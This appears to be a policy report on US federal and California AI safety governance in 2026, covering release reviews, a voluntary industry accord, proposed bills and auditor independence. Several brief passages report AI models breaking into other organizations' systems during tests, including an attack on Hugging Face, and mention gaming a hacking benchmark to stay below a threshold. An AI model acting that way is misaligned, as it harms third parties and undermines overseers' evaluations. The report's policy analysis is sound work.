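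The denial is legally correct, since OpenAI could have offered GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any rule. But two days before the launch, Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick had signed the letter against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier and could have signed another, so OpenAI would have risked losing the product by refusing a request.

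Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after talking with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His comments are some evidence that the extra testing improved the release, though he had good reason to praise the people who would review his next model.

### Pressure on Meta and control over early access

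Meta was the last major American developer without an agreement to let CAISI test its models before release. Deccan Chronicle's *US Presses Meta To Agree To AI Reviews As Security Concerns Rise* relays a June 23 New York Times report, citing four people familiar with the request, that officials were pressing the company by email to sign one. Meta said it expected to reach an agreement. A request to join a voluntary program is not coercion in itself, but Meta received this one within days of the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

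In July CNBC reported that the government was also taking over the decision about which organizations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public could, under a new program called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and Quartz (2026) both summarize CNBC's story. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's unnamed sources disputed that.

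The executive order describes the choice of partners as a collaboration, which differs from a government veto. Lutnick's letter of June 26 and Altman's memo make CNBC's account more believable, because both describe officials deciding who could use a model. Being chosen is valuable to a company. For example, a bank with early access can find and fix its own flaws before criminals have the same tool, while a bank left off the list has to wait. The Center for American Progress gives a political example in which the government quietly approves one party's national committee before an election and not the other's.

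### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The next day it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework, and officials did not argue otherwise. One official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

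People briefed at the meetings described the main terms to Axios, which published them in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not measure. During the review, the models must stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is responsible.

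Officials encouraged companies to submit models almost ready for release. A nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what the public will get, including its safeguards. But a serious problem found at that stage is more likely to delay the launch, which makes joining the program riskier for companies.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. The Commerce Department could have Fable 5 shut off because Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model. The exclusion does spare American open-weight developers a review that their Chinese competitors don't face. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

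People in the industry told Semafor that some companies the White House had not briefed might stay out of the program because they knew too little about it. On September 9, a group of advocacy organizations urged the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished the next day.

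### Four layers of self-policing

Release reviews involve officials in decisions about particular models, whereas the White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks its signatory companies to supervise themselves. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

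The commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. On December 3, officials met the signatories and announced the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
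| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
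| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The clause about entering computer systems responds to the summer's testing incidents, in which models from three of the six signatories broke into other organizations' systems. Unlike the release reviews, the Accord covers models while companies are still training them, so it at least addresses that kind of accident.

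The Accord's weakness is in its first layer, because it sets no standard for how strong a company's controls must be. The other three layers check whether those controls work. If a company monitored only 1% of what its AI agents do, an auditor could still correctly report that the monitoring works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gap if the standards are demanding.

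The December deadlines make the Accord only slightly easier to check. Outsiders will be able to ask on January 1 whether each company has hired an auditor, but none of the announced deadlines requires anyone to finish an audit or publish the results. Auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves. When a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. As with earlier pledges, the Federal Trade Commission could act only if a signatory deceived customers about whether it was keeping its commitments. The commission's chairman is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created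 in October to coordinate federal AI policy.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord itself says it may make sense over time to turn the four layers into law.

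Companies that meet with competitors to agree on standards also risk antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company that follows a standard set by law is much less exposed to such claims.

The Accord has better oversight than the 2023 promises to the Biden White House because it adds an outside check on a company's controls, a role for the board and, since December, some dates. It is narrower in other ways. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, signed the 2023 promises and agreed to publish their models' limits and protect unreleased weights. The Accord's four layers include neither commitment. The 2023 promises also show how a change of president can weaken a pledge. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary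 AI commitments go from here* reports that when reporters asked all 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### Fast action, limited reach

The system's main advantage is speed. Trump signed the executive order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and agencies finished the framework two months after that. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. No legislature could have responded as quickly to a model that turned out to be dangerous, and a few days can matter a great deal if criminals are using it. But the system's informality also let one phone call hold up the executive order for 12 days.

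The voluntary system's reach is much less impressive. The release reviews leave out open models and, under the order's terms, dangers other than hacking. They also begin shortly before release, so they would probably not have prevented OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face during a test in July. The Accord covers training as well as release, but it applies to only six companies, and each chooses how far to go. Neither applies to Chinese developers, whose best open-weight models American companies can download.

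### Secret standards and uneven treatment

Secrecy makes sense for the hacking benchmark. A published test could teach attackers what to try, and developers could train their models to score well on it, or low enough to stay below the threshold. These reasons do not justify hiding the procedure, because the government could publish who makes each decision, how long a review may last and how it chooses trusted partners without revealing any test questions. Agencies routinely revise published rules, so the government could publish the framework even though sources told The Daily Signal that it was likely to change as the technology developed.

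Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework before it was final, while smaller developers, Congress and the public could not. This lets the largest companies influence the rules in ways that outsiders cannot assess. The risk of regulatory capture is greater under the framework than under SB 53, whose text and amendments anyone can read.

The government also treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently, although it considered their models comparable. It used a legal order to stop Anthropic after a release and an informal request to slow OpenAI before one. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against that, but without published criteria, neither company can show that it was treated fairly, and the government cannot easily show it either.

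Allies of both parties have criticized the system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses almost the same phrase. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls the system "vibe policymaking" and argues that the country has neither a reliable way to measure frontier risk nor an institution built to do so.

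Calling the whole system "licensing" slightly overstates it. A licensing agency can refuse an application, and many models reached the market in 2026 with no reported government hold. For the few models that officials considered most dangerous, however, the system differed little from licensing in practice. A licensing law would also have given companies a published standard, a deadline for a decision and usually a right to appeal.

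### When a company objects

A developer that disagrees with the government has few options. If officials ask it to delay a release, it has no formal decision to appeal, and Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The developer can refuse, but without knowing whether the government will respond with an export letter.

An export letter is at least a legal act that a company can challenge. Anthropic could have argued that remote access to a model is not an export. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court. The company would have been left mainly with claims that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed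 the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The time a lawsuit takes also favors the government. Anthropic's fastest court victory over the Pentagon came 17 days after it sued, and the export controls lasted 18 days. A company whose best product is offline will usually do better by negotiating than by suing, even if it expects to win.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Each time the power was used, the government would have to disclose the decision, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Officials could still act with much of the speed they showed in June, but they would have to explain a decision like the one against Fable 5.

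## Binding standards proposed in late 2026

In 2026, the White House asked AI companies to police themselves, while California Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside inspection of AI. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as Random Lengths News reports. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor or verification organization.

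In September, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster. He also asked four experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws. They were Rob Reich of Stanford, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Newsom released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI.

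### California returns to mandates

CalMatters lists the report's main proposals. Some revive parts of SB 1047, and several go further.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety standard** | Reasonable care, through a plan the developer writes | The developer's own plan | Baseline standards set by the state |
| **Outside checks** | Annual compliance audit; the developer picks the auditor | None | Testing by licensed verifiers, whom the state might assign |
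| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to shut models down | No such duty | Developers must demonstrate that ability, and the state can order an emergency shutdown |
| **AI that designs AI** | No limit | No limit | State limits, and disclosure of the computing used |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles | Contractors and former employees added |

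The baseline standards would make the biggest change. Unlike SB 53, a state standard could specify which dangers every developer must test for and how robust its safeguards must be. The final version of SB 1047 would only have required developers to consider the state's guidance.

Writing the standards would be difficult. Newsom's 2025 expert group had warned that AI developers lacked the kind of long experience that building codes are based on, and for many dangers that is still true. But the summer's incidents make some rules easier to write. For example, the state could require someone to confirm that a test environment is sealed off from the internet before a developer uses it to test a model's hacking ability.

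Widening the definition of an incident would matter more than shortening the deadline, since SB 53's definition left out the attack on Hugging Face.

The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. SB 1047 would have required the state to ask a judge for an injunction. An official can order a shutdown within hours, but a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses far outside California, so a company would need a fast way to challenge the order in court.

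The proposed limits on AI that designs AI have no precedent in SB 1047. They concern recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build a more capable successor with little or no human involvement. Models already write software for the companies that train them, so a workable limit would have to distinguish models that help with coding from models that run research by themselves. The proposed requirement that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development is easier to define, and the disclosures would help the state decide where to set a limit.

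### The FRONTIER Act

The first serious proposal in Congress came from a bargain over state law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that on June 4 they released a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

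Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
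| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain an independent verification organization to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

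A new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for frameworks, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The reporting duty would fill a large gap in SB 53 by covering stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This benchmark is weaker than it first appears. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, although many people would refuse to accept that chance. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about benefits and have an obvious reason to be optimistic.

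If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the order, state the conditions for lifting it, and defend it at an expedited hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then go to federal court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure available to it when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June.

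The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage officials from improvising as they did in June, though they might still use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign military use. The bill could also leave them without a remedy for a serious danger that was not yet imminent.

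The penalties are much larger than California's because they accumulate daily. A developer that skipped a $20 million security test could owe up to $1 million for each day of violation. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, its maximum expected penalty would equal the cost of the test after 200 days. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

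The July bill still prohibited new state requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois but did not affect ordinary liability law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

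Trahan then revised the bill. The version summarized on November 19 would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The revision answered safety advocates' main objection but gave up much of what Obernolte had wanted, and he had not endorsed it by early December.

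### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In October he had argued that voluntary safeguards fail because the profit motive is too strong and careful companies risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

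The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government shows that it is too dangerous, while the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for government approval. Requiring approval protects the public better when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, but a slow regulator could hold up a harmless product. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

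The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, Hugging Face could have recovered its losses from OpenAI by showing that OpenAI's models had broken in. California's lawsuit, by contrast, depends partly on showing that OpenAI tested its models carelessly.

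CAISI could also make a company set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. It could require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. None of the other bills compared here gives a regulator such direct control over the pace of research.

The table compares the three proposals. A dash marks a point on which Hashim and colleagues give no details.

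| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | The developer, within federal minimum requirements for its plan | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The federal government |
| **Who tests or checks** | Auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for very large ones | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
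| **Who can block a release** | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary emergency order | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce |
| **Liability** | Civil penalties; criminal penalties for willfully defying an emergency order | — | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| **State law** | July bill: no new state duties on the same subjects. Revision: only weaker state laws give way | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
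| **Start date** | July bill: three sets of federal rules due within 180 days | — | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

The SAFE AI draft's biggest practical weakness is the delay before most of its duties take effect. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those duties would start in December 2028. Federal agencies would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

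Other bills are narrower. The American AI Security Act would require a National Security Agency review before release, usually within 30 days, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The bill therefore probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

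### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic's position changed considerably in six weeks. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

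Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The July FRONTIER Act deserves part of the same criticism, since it uses nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds and also limits officials to one procedure for imminent catastrophic risks. But it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and makes the largest developers prove to a verifier that their safeguards are adequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise its draft.

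On November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access"
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further
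- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar of Texas replied that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

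OpenAI had called for mandatory testing in June, two years after it opposed SB 1047. Its blueprint for a federal law included evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a safety condition on federal purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. This problem affects every bill that depends on outside testing. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give officials 180 days to write rules for verifiers while researchers were still working out how to measure the risks.

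### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. If he is right, the rules Anthropic wants would probably burden its smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act mostly does the reverse. A startup that spent $800 million on AI development over three years would have to report on its models and any serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework, an audit or a verifier. To qualify as very large, a company must have spent at least $10 billion over the same period. If verification cost a company at that threshold $20 million a year, the three-year total would be 0.6% of its AI development spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a supporter who praised these thresholds for sparing "smaller innovators".

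The charge is stronger on preemption. The July bill would have protected the largest developers from stricter state laws, including much of what California's experts proposed in November. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act and the other two bills remove most of that advantage.

Requiring approval before release can also protect established companies, because they have lawyers and testers and can sell existing products while they wait. The size of this effect under the MONITOR Act would depend on which models it covers and how long approval takes.

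Limits on the pace of development are harder to judge. If every company had to improve its models at the same slow rate, a developer one year behind could never catch the leader. But Amodei's waiting period would apply to powerful new models, so it would probably delay the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up.

Amodei has a commercial reason to want binding rules, since Anthropic's safeguards have already lost it some customers and a law could impose similar losses on competitors. But any careful company would have the same reason, even if it sincerely feared that competition would push developers to cut corners on safety. The terms of each bill are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives.

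### Open models, China and other defenses

Mandatory rules could put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, especially in open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that operates in American or foreign commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese developer, but enforcement would be difficult. An American-licensed verifier is unlikely to get unrestricted access to a laboratory in Beijing, and the Commerce Department could not recall a Chinese model that Americans had downloaded.

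One response, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off U.S. government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would not affect private companies that don't sell such software to agencies.

The concern about China should count more against some rules than others. Incident reports and audits would do little to slow an American developer. A mandatory wait or a limit on growth could shorten its lead by months, so there is a much stronger reason to seek an agreement with China before using such limits for long. Requiring approval before release would burden open-weight developers most, but approval is also most needed for their models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

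Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less emphasis on controlling models. In their November essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. On this view, the government would be wrong to focus mostly on a few developers while water systems and hospitals remain easy to hack.

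The two approaches can work together. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, also wants more staff and money for the federal agency that helps local governments and infrastructure owners defend their networks. Better defenses would help even against foreign models that American regulators had not tested. Defense is less reassuring against a new biological weapon, because preventing a model from helping someone make it may save many more lives than responding afterward.

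### Who pays and who chooses the verifier

Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts depend on verifiers being free to displease the companies they examine. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier. The Act leaves rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the new under secretary, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. If only five companies were in the top tier, a verifier that lost one client would lose a fifth of its potential clients.

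Anthropic's October draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from withholding a fee after a bad report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year. California's experts suggested that the state could assign verifiers, which would keep developers from choosing lenient ones even if they still paid for the work.

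Auditors can face pressure from AI companies even when those companies do not pay them. METR accepts no money for its reviews of AI companies, yet Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Because METR relies on companies for access, a legal right to access would strengthen a verifier's independence at least as much as changing who pays the verifier.

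The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see unredacted documents, records and assessments at any time, which is far more than the White House Accord guarantees to the auditors its signatories must hire. But documents contain only what a developer chose to record, so a verifier that suspects a hidden danger also needs to run its own tests on the model. The SAFE AI draft addresses this need most directly by putting government evaluators inside the company.

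The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors licensed private verifiers over a larger CAISI because the necessary tests have not been invented yet. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also supports licensed verifiers because they can adapt as models and safety practices change. Gottheimer answers that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

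Competition among verifiers could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones if developers choose their own verifiers. As a compromise, private groups could develop and run most tests, with the state assigning the groups to companies, while officials with security clearances handle tests that involve classified weapons information. California and Congress could also revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence, though a verifier's close relationship with a developer may be hard to detect from outside.

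### Prospects after the November elections

By December 5, 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law, and the November recommendations had no legal effect. In California, SB 53 was in force, and SB 813 and AB 1405 had been signed. New York's law would take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits would start in 2028.

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped to put the FRONTIER Act in a package for a floor vote in December. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, also wanted to pass his kill switch bill before the session ended.

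The elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings and set the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, up to 31 House Republicans. In early December the SAFE AI draft had one Republican sponsor.

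President Trump has resisted rules that he thinks would slow the industry, and lawmakers still disagree about preemption and which safety measures to include, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The legislative framework that the White House published in March covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so it overlaps little with the frontier safety bills. Incident reporting and independent audits seem the easiest measures to agree on, since both already exist in state law and the largest developers have endorsed versions of them.

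Public opinion may help the bills' sponsors. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI safety caucus. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and has promised to introduce federal safety legislation.

California could act sooner, since its legislature returns on December 7 and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He did not mention state safety standards or limits on AI that designs AI in that statement, so the future of those proposals is less certain. A federal law with the July FRONTIER Act's preemption clause could block much of what California enacts, while the revised version would let the state go further than Congress.
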